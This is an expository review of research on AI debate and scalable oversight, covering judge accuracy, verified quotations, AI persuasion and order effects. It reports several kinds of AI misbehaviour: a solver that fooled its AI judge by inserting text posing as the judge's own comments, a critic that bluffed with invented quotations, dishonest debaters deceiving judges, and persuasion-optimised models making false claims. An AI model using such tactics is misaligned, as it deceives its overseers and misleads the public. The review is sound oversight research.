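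*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added rebuttals to existing arguments. Ten professional writers produced the counterarguments, and earned a larger bonus when the answer they defended was wrong and a judge chose it. The researchers tried out 32 judges and kept the better 16, who could consult the story and had up to five minutes per judgment. They judged each question after the opening arguments and again after the counterarguments, and could abstain if unsure.

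The counterarguments made almost no difference to judges' accuracy. Judges were correct 72.8% of the time after the opening arguments and 72.2% after the counterarguments. In a condition with quotations but no arguments, they were correct 74.8% of the time after both the first and second turns. When the researchers changed the scoring to reward abstaining below 75% confidence, judges were wrong 13.3% of the time with the full exchange and 13.7% without arguments. Neither the arguments nor the second turn had a significant effect on accuracy.

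In a sample of these exchanges, raters found the arguments and counterarguments for correct answers better, on average, than those for incorrect ones, so the writers seem to have managed the first two steps reasonably well. Either the judges did not use the arguments well, or they had little to gain from them because they could look at the story themselves.

Michael and colleagues removed that second possibility in 2023 by hiding the story from the judge. Nineteen people served as debaters and judges, including twelve undergraduates from New York University's debate team. Judges picked the correct answer in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies (*p* = 0.04). Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0 for consultancies. Dishonest advisers in consultancies deceived the judge 40% of the time.

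The difference is less certain than the *p*-value suggests. The researchers introduced consultancy months after they began collecting debates, and the pool of participants changed over that period. The same people judged many sessions, and some sessions shared a story or a question, so the verdicts were not fully independent. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, judges were about as accurate in debates (78% of 87) as in consultancies (80% of 76). The AI debaters engaged less with their opponents' arguments (judges rated them 1.6 out of 5 on this, against 2.5 for the human debaters), which might explain why AI debate did no better than consultancy.

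A year later, Khan and colleagues' *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* found a clear difference with AI debaters. A newer model, GPT-4-Turbo, wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a second AI model picked the one most likely to persuade a judge. Across 953 verdicts, 21 human judges were right in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies. In a separate test, judges who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time. The verdicts covered only 47 questions, so the result is less certain for reading comprehension in general than for those questions.

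### What verified quotations contribute

Michael and colleagues name three differences that could explain why their debates helped and the earlier ones did not. Their debates had no fixed length, so a debater always had to expect another reply. Their judges could ask questions. The judges also could not read the story, so they had to rely on the debaters.

The later experiment makes the first two explanations less likely. Khan and colleagues fixed every debate at three rounds, and they found that judges who only read a finished transcript were as accurate as judges who took part and asked questions. The hidden story remains a possible explanation, but the experiments also differed in their debaters, judges and choice of questions.

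When the judge can't see the story, all of the judge's evidence comes from the debaters. If quotations are verified, a dishonest debater can misinterpret a passage but cannot invent one. In the Reno debate, the equivalent would be letting each side show the judge a few lines from an atlas. Quotations also helped the judges in the one-turn experiment, even though the arguments did not.

Khan and colleagues tested the effects of quotations and arguments separately, though only with an AI judge. The judge was most accurate when debaters could only quote, less accurate when they could quote and argue, and least accurate when they could only argue. The arguments helped the dishonest debater explain away passages that would otherwise have counted against it. Of the 21 human judges, 16 answered a survey, and 81% of those said they relied mostly on quotations.

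Quotations alone cannot explain debate's advantage over consultancy, because single advisers in the experiment by Michael and colleagues used more new quoted text per round than the two debaters together (402 characters against 362). But a dishonest adviser can leave out the passage that settles the question. Judges failed to get the key evidence from the adviser in 52% of the wrong consultancy verdicts that Michael and colleagues analysed, and in 74% of those that Khan and colleagues analysed.

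A debate opponent can rebut an argument by supplying the missing passage. This rebuttal works by adding evidence, so the judge does not have to follow a long criticism of someone's reasoning. The third and fourth steps become easier because the judge compares two genuine passages and decides which answer they fit better.

Michael and colleagues suggest that rebuttal also helps because the judge has some reason to believe a claim the opponent cannot refute, even without a quotation. This would explain why debaters quoted less than advisers but still left judges better informed. The two explanations are compatible, and the human experiments cannot separate them because none compared hidden-story debates with and without verified quotations.

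The distinction matters for the questions AI debate is meant to answer. Some of these questions come with something like a quotable text, such as a data set or a program that the judge can run. For others, the evidence may be too large to excerpt or too technical for the judge to read. Khan and colleagues limit their conclusions to debates with verified evidence, because without it a dishonest debater could make up a story in which its answer is correct.

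### Where misjudged debates went wrong

Both research teams read the debates that judges got wrong and recorded the causes of each error. An error can have several causes, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

| Cause of a wrong verdict | Step that failed | Michael and colleagues | Khan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest debater used the evidence poorly | Finding or stating the flaw | 46% | 67% |
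| Honest debater did not properly answer the opponent | Stating the flaw | 21% | 26% |
| Judge missed a clear argument or key evidence | Understanding the reply | 38% | 25% |
| Judge followed a mistaken intuition | Adjusting the right claim | 29% | 5% |
| Judge ended the debate after one round | No chance to reply | 25% | Not possible |
| Judge ended the debate right after changing sides | No chance to reply | 8% | Not possible |

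The most common cause of judges' errors in both experiments was an honest debater who left out a useful passage or chose a poor one. Khan and colleagues often found that the honest debater had never used a quotation from the story that would have proved the correct answer or disproved the opponent's claim. Both teams take this as a sign that better debaters would make judges more accurate. That is plausible, but training would also improve the dishonest debater, whose missed opportunities are harder to see. To identify one, a researcher has to think of a deceptive argument that nobody made and guess whether the judge would have believed it.

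In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, judges decided when to end each debate, and they stopped too soon in eight of the 24 debates they misjudged. Six of those eight ended after a single round. In the other two, the judge changed sides and ended the debate at once, so the debater who had just lost the judge's support could not respond.

The scoring rule gave judges a small reason to stop by deducting 0.05 points for each extra round. But a judge with 80% on the true answer would make up that deduction if another round raised the figure to 83%. Michael and colleagues propose requiring at least one more round after the first round and after any change of sides. The later experiment ruled out both errors by fixing the number of rounds at three.

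These tallies are limited as evidence about causes because they cover only debates that ended in a wrong verdict. Judges may also have been inattentive or stopped after one round in many debates they got right. To know whether stopping early raises the risk of error, researchers would have to compare how often judges did so in debates they got right and debates they got wrong. The people assigning the causes also knew the correct answer, which can make a missed clue look more obvious than it was.

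Michael and colleagues did not tell judges to punish lies, but judges usually turned strongly against a debater caught in an obvious one. This helps the honest debater when the accusation is true. In some debates, however, the dishonest debater used a false rebuttal to persuade the judge that the honest one had lied, and in others the honest debater had misread the story and said something false.

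### Further rounds with AI judges

Experiments with AI judges are cheaper than those with human judges, so researchers have used them to test different numbers of debate rounds. The results are only indirect evidence about people, who differ from AI judges in what they overlook and what persuades them.

When both debaters write at the same time, a one-round debate contains two opening statements and no rebuttal. Khan and colleagues found that their AI judges were no more accurate after more rounds, and that the weakest judges became less accurate. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024), an AI judge was equally accurate with one-turn and two-turn debates.

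Arnesen and colleagues also used a "double consultancy", in which the judge hears from an adviser for each answer but the advisers cannot respond to each other. On easier questions, the judge was right 82.5% of the time with debate, 82.2% with double consultancy and 73.5% with a single adviser. On harder questions, the figures were 65.7%, 62.0% and 56.7%. Most of the advantage over a single adviser came from hearing both sides. The chance to respond to the other side may have added a few points on the harder questions.

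*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the tests to nine sets of questions, including mathematics, logic and science. AI judges were generally more accurate with debate than with consultancy. When the debaters could read an article that the judge could not, all but the weakest judge also did better with debate than when answering alone. When judge and debaters had the same information, the results were mixed. On text questions, the weakest and the strongest of the four judges did worse with debate than when answering alone, and the other two gained little or nothing. Reducing debates from three rounds to one made no significant difference.

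The researchers then read 24 debates that their strongest judge had got wrong. Twelve were about logic puzzles in which one answer contained a valid chain of reasoning and the other a faulty one. The judge had made a logical error in eleven of these. The losing debater had often identified the flaw correctly, but the judge did not use that point. In those cases, the first two steps had succeeded and one of the last two had failed.

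The other twelve involved questions that invite common misconceptions, and their causes varied. In six, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater chose a reading that suited its answer. In two, the dishonest debater got an inattentive judge to focus on only part of the question. A rebuttal can address both problems, but only if the judge realises that the dispute is about what the question means.

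### When a critic's first message is enough

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied a simpler exchange. One AI system proposed a solution to a coding problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a second could agree or disagree with it. A weaker AI judge then decided whether the solution was correct. Neither system had to defend an assigned answer, and the judge could see the whole problem.

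In three of five debater-judge pairings, judges scored 7 to 16 points higher when they heard both the proposer and the critic than when they heard only the proposer. In the other two pairings, the critic had no measurable effect. The score gave equal weight to performance on correct and incorrect solutions. The improvement came mostly from judges rejecting wrong solutions they would otherwise have accepted.

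In the successful pairings, the critic's first message produced the full benefit. That message was already a rebuttal, because the critic had read the finished solution before writing it. The later replies argued about whether the critic was right, and removing all of them left 94% to 99% of the verdicts unchanged.

In the successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's objection against the problem. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the disagreement instead of testing it. In one of those two, reviewers sampled correct verdicts and found that the judge had checked the solution for itself in 82% of cases without a critic and 31% with one. Five pairings are too few to show which of these two differences matters more. Human judges may also do less checking of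 their own when somebody else appears to have done it.

The 2026 training study by Kenton and colleagues shows when a second reply can be useful. One system, the solver, learned to solve mathematics problems, a critic learned to attack its solutions, and a weaker AI judge decided whether each solution was correct. Without a critic, the solver increasingly learned to fool the judge, for example by inserting comments that appeared to come from the judge itself. The solver's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. With a critic, it peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. A solver rewarded according to the true answers reached 77.3%, so adding the critic produced about 45% of the gain that using the true answers did.

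Letting the solver reply to the critic gave no advantage over a single critique with the standard judge. The researchers then weakened the judge by switching off its hidden reasoning and limiting its responses to fewer than fifty words. With this weaker judge, a single critique was better than none, and adding the solver's reply was better still. The reply made the solver nearly as accurate as it had been with the standard judge and a single critique.

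Part of the reason may be that the critic had learned to bluff. It often made up quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and this easily persuaded the weakened judge. In its reply, the solver could tell the judge that these objections were false. The replies were poorly argued and relied on capital letters and accusations, but the judge paid more attention to the mathematics after reading them.

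If this explanation is right, a second reply helps most when the judge cannot tell a real flaw from an invented one. People judging questions beyond their expertise are often in that position, so later rounds may help them more than they help a capable AI judge. The comparison between people and the weakened judge is imperfect, because that judge had almost no room to think, while a person can reread the exchange and work through a doubtful step.

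In a further experiment, Kenton and colleagues gave the critic the true answers as feedback during training. It learned to classify solutions accurately as correct or incorrect when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. They suspect that the judge's verdicts were too hard to change, or too inconsistent, for the critic to learn what would convince the judge.

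## Sound arguments against persuasive style

The critic in Kenton and colleagues' experiment could bluff successfully because a weakened AI judge could not tell an invented flaw from a real one. Human judges face the same difficulty when a speaker presents a bad argument well, and researchers disagree about how often they overcome it. The psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo argue that this depends on how much thought people give to a message. Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, who study the evolution of reasoning, think people are better critics of others' arguments than of their own. Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford use probability theory to calculate how much an argument should change a listener's mind, which gives a standard for measuring mistakes.

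### Two routes to persuasion

Petty and Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model describes two ways of forming an opinion. People taking the central route think about the arguments themselves, while those taking the peripheral route rely on cues they can notice without following the arguments, such as the speaker's expertise or the length of the message. People take the central route when they are both motivated and able to think about the arguments.

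Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, tested the theory on undergraduates. The students heard arguments for requiring everyone to pass a comprehensive exam in their main subject before graduating. Some believed that the exam might start the following year and affect them, others that it was ten years away. The arguments were strong or weak, and supposedly came from either a national commission on higher education or a high-school class. The quality of the arguments had more influence than the source among students who might have to take the exam, while the source had more influence among the others.

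Chaiken (1980) found a similar pattern with a speaker's likability. People with little stake in the issue changed their opinions more after one argument from a likable speaker than after five from an unlikable one. For people with a large stake, the five arguments worked slightly better. In *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct*, O'Keefe reports that many studies have found that strong arguments have a greater advantage over weak ones when people think more about the message. A speaker with poor arguments therefore has a reason to discourage scrutiny.

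However, researchers in this tradition usually call an argument strong if it prompted mostly favourable thoughts in an earlier test group. Their experiments therefore show that careful listeners respond more to arguments that seem good on reflection, but not that they can detect a false argument that also seems good. The claim that the Californian coast slants too little to matter, for example, might easily prompt mostly favourable thoughts.

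The model predicts that rewarding debate judges for correct verdicts will help only those who can follow the arguments. When a question is beyond their expertise, even conscientious judges may fail to follow the arguments and instead favor the side that wrote more or sounded more expert.

### Critics of other people's arguments

Mercier and Sperber argue that reasoning evolved mainly for persuading other people and for deciding whether to believe them. Speakers can put little effort into a first argument because listeners will object if it isn't good enough, but listeners who accept bad arguments get misled. Mercier and Sperber therefore expect people to be more demanding of others' arguments than of their own. This would suit a debate judge, who only has to evaluate arguments.

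In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2015) asked participants to solve reasoning problems and justify their answers. Participants then evaluated arguments about the same problems that were presented as other people's, but one of them was their own. Among those who did not notice, 56% in one experiment and 58% in another rejected their own argument, more often when it was invalid. Business Insider reported that the share of these participants with the right answer rose from 41% to 62% in the first experiment and from 43% to 64% in the second.

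About half the participants noticed the trick, and the researchers left them out of the analysis. Those who noticed tended to have done well on the problems, according to *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, Discover magazine's report on the study. The remaining participants may have paid little attention the first time, so the improvement might partly reflect a more careful second look. But they had already been given a chance to revise their answers, and most had left them unchanged.

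Arguments can also spread a correct answer that people find hard to believe. In *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, Claidière, Trouche and Mercier gave large groups a reasoning problem with a counterintuitive solution. The correct answer spread when group members could discuss it, but spread little or not at all when they could only show each other their answers.

A stronger version of the claim is that cues hardly affect how people evaluate an argument. Mercier and Sperber (2019) expect trust in a speaker to influence how much effort people put into understanding an argument, but not what they conclude once they have made that effort. Their example is a mathematical proof, which should convince a competent reader equally whether a scoundrel or an honest person presents it. In a first test, people gave equally strong arguments similar ratings whether the source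 was highly trusted or highly distrusted.

These results are most relevant to debates in which the judge can check an argument against the problem itself. Someone solving a logic puzzle has all the information needed to see that an answer is right. The judge in the Reno debate can follow every step of the reasoning and still not know whether Los Angeles is at 118 degrees west. If Mercier and Sperber are right, such a judge should notice faulty reasoning from either side but could still accept a false factual claim in a well-reasoned argument.

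### How far an argument should move a judge

Logic textbooks class the argument from ignorance as a fallacy, meaning that it supposedly proves nothing. The argument treats a lack of evidence against a claim as evidence for it. The judge in the Reno debate reasoned this way, deciding for Reno partly because the dishonest debater never disputed the city's longitude. On Hahn and Oaksford's Bayesian account, such an argument may be strong or weak depending on the probabilities involved.

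In this approach, the strength of an argument is how much it should change a person's beliefs, as *A Bayesian Agent-Based Framework for Argument Exchange Across Networks* (2023) explains. The main quantity is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing some evidence if a claim is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. A ratio of 1 means the evidence is irrelevant to the claim.

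Suppose the judge starts with a 30% belief that Reno is further west. If it is, the dishonest debater has little to say against the longitude given for Reno and leaves it undisputed 90% of the time. If Los Angeles were further west, that longitude would be wrong, and a capable opponent would leave it undisputed only 30% of the time. When no one disputes it, the judge multiplies each starting belief by the matching probability of no dispute, which gives 0.30 × 0.9 = 0.27 for Reno and 0.70 × 0.3 = 0.21 for Los Angeles. The new belief in Reno is 0.27 ÷ (0.27 + 0.21), or 56%. The first row of the table shows this case, and the other rows show cases with different evidence.

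| What the judge notices | Probability if Reno is further west | Probability if Los Angeles is further west | Likelihood ratio | New belief in Reno |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A capable opponent does not dispute Reno's longitude | 90% | 30% | 3.0 | 56% |
| A careless opponent does not dispute it | 90% | 80% | 1.1 | 33% |
| The debater arguing for Reno uses technical terms | 70% | 70% | 1.0 | 30% |

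When an opponent doesn't challenge an argument, that is good evidence the argument is sound if the opponent is capable, but almost no evidence if the opponent is careless. This is another reason debate needs debaters who look for each other's mistakes.

In 2004, Oaksford and Hahn tested whether people respond to such differences. Participants read short conversations in which someone argued that a drug did or did not have side effects, citing either one experiment or fifty. They found the arguments more convincing with fifty experiments than with one. They also gave arguments from ignorance some weight, though less than arguments based on a positive finding. Both results agree with the theory, but they show only that people adjust in the right direction, and a debate judge also has to adjust by roughly the right amount.

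It is hard for a judge to decide how much weight to give a debater's style, because that depends on how often liars use the same style. In ordinary life, people who know a subject may use its technical terms more often than people who are bluffing, so it is reasonable for a listener to give jargon some weight. Training can remove this difference by teaching both debaters to use whatever wins. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 30% chance that the answer is Reno rather than Los Angeles, and still believes that jargon is twice as likely from the side with the true answer. When the debater arguing for Los Angeles uses jargon, the judge's belief in Reno falls to 18%, although neither debater has given any evidence.

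### Four styles in debates about a detective story

Liu and colleagues at Brown University tested how style affects human judges, using debates about four short detective stories. In each debate, one AI system accused the culprit, and the other accused the innocent suspect whom readers of the story had found most suspicious. Each side described the case, made its accusation and then rebutted the other. Both had read the story and were not allowed to invent evidence.

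Each story had one plain debate. The researchers then created versions in which one side used a style aimed at one of four biases: anchoring (giving too much weight to what came first), overlooking fallacies, trusting jargon and preferring longer arguments. They made two versions of each style for the side accusing the culprit and two for the side accusing the innocent suspect. With the plain debate, that makes 17 debates per story and 68 in all.

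The researchers kept a styled debate only if the style moved at least one of six AI judges toward the styled side and moved none toward the other side. Because of this selection, the effect would probably be smaller in typical debates, but training also favours whatever has swayed a judge before.

The 369 judges earned $4.50, plus $0.50 if they named the culprit, and had to go through every speech before deciding. The side that always spoke first won 66.9% of verdicts when it used one of the styles and 49.7% when its opponent did. On average, verdicts shifted 8.6 points toward the side using the style, which is half the difference between those two figures.

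In the plain debates, however, the side that spoke first won 70.8% of the time, slightly more than when it used one of the styles. On these figures, only the second speaker benefited from style. But only 72 people judged plain debates, so the 70.8% could be off by about 10 points either way, and we can't tell from this experiment whether style helped both speakers equally.

| Style | Shift toward the styled side (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval | Judges who identified the styled side | Judges who also identified the style |
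|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 | 32% | 8% |
| Fallacies | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 | 24% | 8% |
| Jargon | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 | 28% | 8% |
| Length | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 | 35% | 21% |

No single style had a statistically significant effect, since only 72 to 76 people judged debates with each one. The estimates are also too close together to rank the styles. The longer speeches included some extra content, so their effect may not come from style alone.

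After giving their verdicts, judges answered questions about bias in the debate. In styled debates, 55% said they had noticed bias, compared with 49% in plain debates. Only 30% correctly identified the styled side, and 11% identified both the side and the style. Judges who identified the styled side chose it less often than the others (48% against 63%). Noticing a style might help people resist it. But because the questions came after the verdict, judges may also have been more willing to call a side biased once they had rejected it.

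Judges who identified which side was using a persuasive style were about as accurate as the others (52% versus 51%). The study's design makes this expected, because the true side used the styles as often as the false side. A judge who distrusts the side using them therefore rejects the right answer about as often as the wrong one. To become more accurate, the judge would have to ignore the style and weigh the arguments.

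Judges who were familiar with a bias or had experience judging debates were no less susceptible to it. Judges who rated their confidence at 6 or 7 out of 7 were right less than half the time, and more confident judges were somewhat more likely to choose the side with the persuasive style.

Accuracy was also close to guessing in the plain debates, where 37 of 72 verdicts (51%) were correct. It ranged from 29% to 72% across stories. The researchers had deliberately picked an innocent person who looked suspicious in each story, and the debates often left the judge without decisive evidence. Style may have less influence when one side can show the judge such evidence.

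The researchers rewrote only the styled side's speeches, so the opponent could not respond to the style by pointing out a fallacy or complaining about padding. A live opponent might reduce the style's effect by doing this, but might also fail or accuse an honest debater of tricks that the debater had not used.

The results fit parts of all three accounts. Petty and Cacioppo's model explains why cues influenced judges when the evidence did not clearly settle the case. Inattention explains the results less fully, because the judges had a small incentive to be right and had to spend time on every speech. Mercier and Sperber's theory implies that judges would penalise fallacies in someone else's argument. The estimated effect is in the opposite direction, but its interval includes a small penalty.

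A persuasive style contained no information about the culprit, so by Bayesian theory the judges should have given it a likelihood ratio of 1. In the model Liu and colleagues fitted, a style multiplied a side's odds of winning by 1.44, so the judges as a group treated it roughly like evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.4.

### AI persuaders without an opponent

Much larger experiments have examined how AI systems persuade people without an opposing debater. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three of them, with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement before and after talking to an AI system that was trying to change their minds. The experiments covered 707 issues and compared 19 models and eight strategies, including storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values.

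Telling the model to give facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Using information about the individual participant added only about 0.4 points. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion.

The changes that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o used the facts-and-evidence strategy, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% when it used other strategies. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinions by 15.9 points. Conversations of that kind contained about 22 checkable claims, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with averages of about 6 claims and 16% across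 all conditions.

The false claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. In one condition, a model told to use fabricated information made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The two may occur together because a model producing many facts runs out of reliable ones and continues with worse ones.

One of the training methods resembles debate. For each turn of the conversation, the system generated at least twelve possible replies, and a second model picked the one predicted to persuade the participant most, with no reward for accuracy. On open-source models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points, even though nobody had asked for false statements.

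In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in nearly 19,000 conversations. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, had paid time to research them and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000. These debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI systems moved opinions by 4.6 points more. In a separate test, AI was over three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for a charity.

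AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply. AI replies averaged 294 words and appeared within a second, while debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers limited AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it was no more persuasive than debaters who had trained against it.

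Participants mostly could not tell when a claim was false. The share of a speaker's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (*r* = 0.05) with listeners' sense that the speaker had lied or made things up. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. The researchers suggest that people may take a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case, which would be a cue in Petty and Cacioppo's sense. But they could not rule out that each claim persuades on its own, or that a speaker who makes more claims is more likely to make one that suits the listener.

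Length itself may matter less than these results suggest. In *Just the Facts* (2026), AI argued against conspiracy theories that people believed. Asking the AI to be brief halved its output, from 1,226 to 588 words per conversation, and cut its claims by about a third, but did not detectably weaken its persuasive effect. Only removing evidence and reasoned counterargument detectably weakened it. The two findings are compatible if each further claim adds less than the one before. In the debater experiment, the AI lost 4.2 points when its claims dropped from 37 to 12. If persuasion rises with the logarithm of the number of claims, cutting a third of them would lower its score by about 1.5 points, which a smaller experiment could easily miss.

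### Does truth give a persuader an advantage?

The experiments on political opinions cannot show whether the truth is easier to argue for. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing this. They asked people to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an AI system with its safeguards removed then argued for or against it. A fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false. Belief rose by 13.6 points when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it, but the difference in size could be due to chance. Participants also rated the arguments for the theories as stronger than those against them.

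When instructed to use only accurate claims, the model still lowered belief in the theories by 11.0 points when arguing against them, but raised it by only 4.6 when arguing for them. The second effect shrank partly because the model sometimes ended up arguing against the theory it was supposed to promote. When it did promote the theory, it sometimes misled people by selecting true statements and leaving out their context. Verified quotations in a debate can mislead in the same way.

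Jones and colleagues found that, among people who initially disagreed with the AI adviser, it changed 81% of answers when it argued for the correct one and 71% when it argued for the wrong one. The gap was about 1 percentage point for people who had been 50% confident in their answer and 17 points for those who had been 90% confident, mainly because people who were confident and right were hard to mislead. Knowing the subject did not make people more resistant, but enjoying effortful thinking did, as Petty and Cacioppo's model would predict.

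Debate is meant for questions on which judges are often unsure, and on such questions these experiments found little or no natural advantage for the truth. Any advantage the honest debater has on them probably has to come from the exchange between the two sides.

### What the results can predict about debate

Experiments on persuasion without an opponent are a good model of consultancy. They suggest that an adviser arguing for a false answer could mislead many people, and that judges' sense of whether someone is lying would help them little. They also show how a dishonest debater could mislead judges with any claim that the opponent leaves unanswered.

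The experiments cannot predict who would win a debate. Two equally capable AI debaters can both supply dozens of claims, so the advantage an AI had over a human may cancel out. The experiments also don't show how much of the persuasive effect would survive a reply. Costello and colleagues provide some evidence on this. After an AI system had promoted a theory, a second conversation corrected its false claims, and belief fell to 5.8 points below where it had started. But the researchers also told participants that the first conversation had misled them, whereas the judge of a debate hears each side accuse the other and isn't told whom to believe.

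The number of claims may cause a different problem when both sides argue. At the estimated maximum for persuasion in the 2025 experiments, a conversation would contain 22 claims, 30% of them false, which is between six and seven false statements. An honest opponent may need several sentences to refute each one. The debates run by Carro and colleagues limited turns to 100 words, so an honest debater could not have answered them all in one turn. The limit also restricts how many claims the dishonest debater can make, so whether the honest debater is at a disadvantage depends on whether false claims take fewer words to make than to refute.

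Selecting for persuasion can have different effects with and without an opponent. In the political conversations, choosing the most persuasive of several drafts made claims less accurate. Khan and colleagues used a similar method in their debates, and AI judges reached more correct verdicts when debaters were more persuasive. The two experiments measured different outcomes, the accuracy of claims and the correctness of verdicts, and a judge can reach the right verdict after reading some false claims. The debates also had an opponent who could reply and quotations that the judge could trust, both of which the political conversations lacked. It remains unclear which of these made persuasion and accuracy rise together.

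## Why the order of arguments changes a judgment

Two debates with the same arguments can end in different verdicts because the speakers went in a different order. Psychologists call the effect primacy when what comes first has more influence, and recency when what comes last does. Frederick Lund proposed a law of primacy in 1925, after students who read documents on both sides of a controversial issue were influenced more by the one they read first. Cromwell published the opposite result in 1950. According to the encyclopedia article *Primacy/Recency Effects*, later studies found primacy in some cases, recency in others and sometimes neither. Researchers therefore began to ask what produces each effect.

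### Forgetting

In 1959 Norman Miller and Donald Campbell tested whether forgetting could explain the conflicting results. They edited the transcript of a lawsuit over a defective vaporizer into two blocks, one supporting the plaintiff and the other supporting the defence (LibreTexts, *Primacy and Recency Effects*). Some participants got the plaintiff's side first and others the defence's. The second side followed either immediately or a week later, and participants gave their opinions either right after it or another week later.

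People forget quickly at first and then more slowly, so an old message loses less in the next week than a fresh one does. Miller and Campbell also assumed that the first message on a topic leaves a slightly more lasting trace. Some invented numbers show how their predictions follow. Suppose that each message has a strength of 100 when fresh. A week after its own delivery, the first message has fallen to 45 and the second to 35. Two weeks after its delivery, the first has also fallen to 35.

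| Timing | Strength of first side | Strength of second side | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sides together, verdict at once | 100 | 100 | Little or no order effect |
| Sides together, verdict a week later | 45 | 35 | Primacy |
| A week between sides, verdict at once | 45 | 100 | Recency |
| A week between sides, verdict a week later | 35 | 35 | Little or no order effect |

Primacy and recency appeared at the timings the table predicts, and the other two timings produced no clear effect. But Miller and Campbell also tested what participants remembered of the trial, and these memories did not account for their opinions. Memory may therefore not be the reason the table's predictions were correct.

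The judge of an AI debate usually reads both sides in one sitting and decides at once, as in the first row, so forgetting should not favour either debater much. Forgetting could matter more if the debate ran over several days or the judge waited a week before ruling. Letting the judge reread the transcript before deciding would remove most of this effect.

### Reading later arguments in the light of earlier ones

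*Learning about causal relations that change over time* notes that a description listing someone's good traits before the bad ones leaves a better impression than the same list reversed. Solomon Asch, who published the classic experiments on this in 1946, thought the first traits changed the meaning of the later ones. Stubbornness, for instance, may look like firmness in a person already described as intelligent.

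Order could have a similar effect in the Reno debate. A judge who hears about the Pacific first may picture Los Angeles at the left edge of the map and treat the slant of the coast as a minor detail. If the two longitudes come first, the judge may think the ocean is irrelevant.

Even a provisional conclusion can influence later judgment. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* describes an experiment in which students acting as jurors gave a tentative verdict, which then affected their final one. In another experiment, Holyoak and Simon found that people's ratings of the arguments in a complicated legal case shifted to fit the verdict they reached. This suggests that the weight a judge gives an argument can change as the judge reaches a conclusion, so the judgment is not simply a sum of fixed weights.

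Reinterpretation does not always favour the first speaker. In Adelman's *Demonstrating the Effect of Context on the Information Processing*, a talk about experiments with Patriot air defence crews, crews kept their first reading of the situation when they could explain away the latest information. Otherwise, the latest information had more influence. In a debate, a vague objection may therefore achieve little if it comes second, while a verified quotation that contradicts the first speaker may have more influence than if it had come first.

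A later argument or result can also bear directly on an earlier one. *Do Researchers Anchor Their Beliefs on the Outcome of an Initial Study?* tested whether students and academics keep relying on the result of a small first study when a larger one contradicts it. The researchers had predicted a primacy effect but found a recency effect. A failed replication reduced trust in an effect more than a failed first experiment did, presumably because readers took the replication as evidence about the earlier result. A rebuttal also addresses an earlier speech, so some of the influence of coming last may be reasonable.

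It is less clear how order affects judges who try harder. *Primacy/Recency Effects* reports evidence from Duane Wegener and colleagues that people who are willing and able to think about a message are influenced more by what they hear first (primacy), while others tend to be influenced more by what they hear last (recency). It also reports Philip Tetlock's finding that both effects shrink when people feel responsible for a decision. Rewarding judges for accuracy might therefore reduce order effects, or it might only replace recency with primacy.

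### The belief-adjustment model

Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn offered a more exact account in 1992. Their belief-adjustment model describes a person who holds a belief and revises it as evidence arrives. White, Pothos and Jarrett (2020), in *The cost of asking*, set out its main equation:

*S*ₖ = *S*ₖ₋₁ + *w*ₖ[*s*(*x*ₖ) − *R*]

Here *S*ₖ is the strength of belief after the *k*th piece of evidence, *x*ₖ, on a scale from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). *S*ₖ₋₁ is the belief just before that piece, and *S*₀ is the starting belief. The term *s*(*x*ₖ) is the person's own rating of the evidence, *R* is the reference point for that rating, and *w*ₖ is the weight the evidence receives.

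When people judge whether evidence supports or opposes a claim, *R* is 0 and *s*(*x*ₖ) ranges from −1 to 1, with negative values for opposing evidence. When they estimate a quantity, such as how likeable somebody is, *R* is the current belief, and each new item moves the belief towards that item's value. Reaching a verdict on a debate is more like judging evidence for or against a claim.

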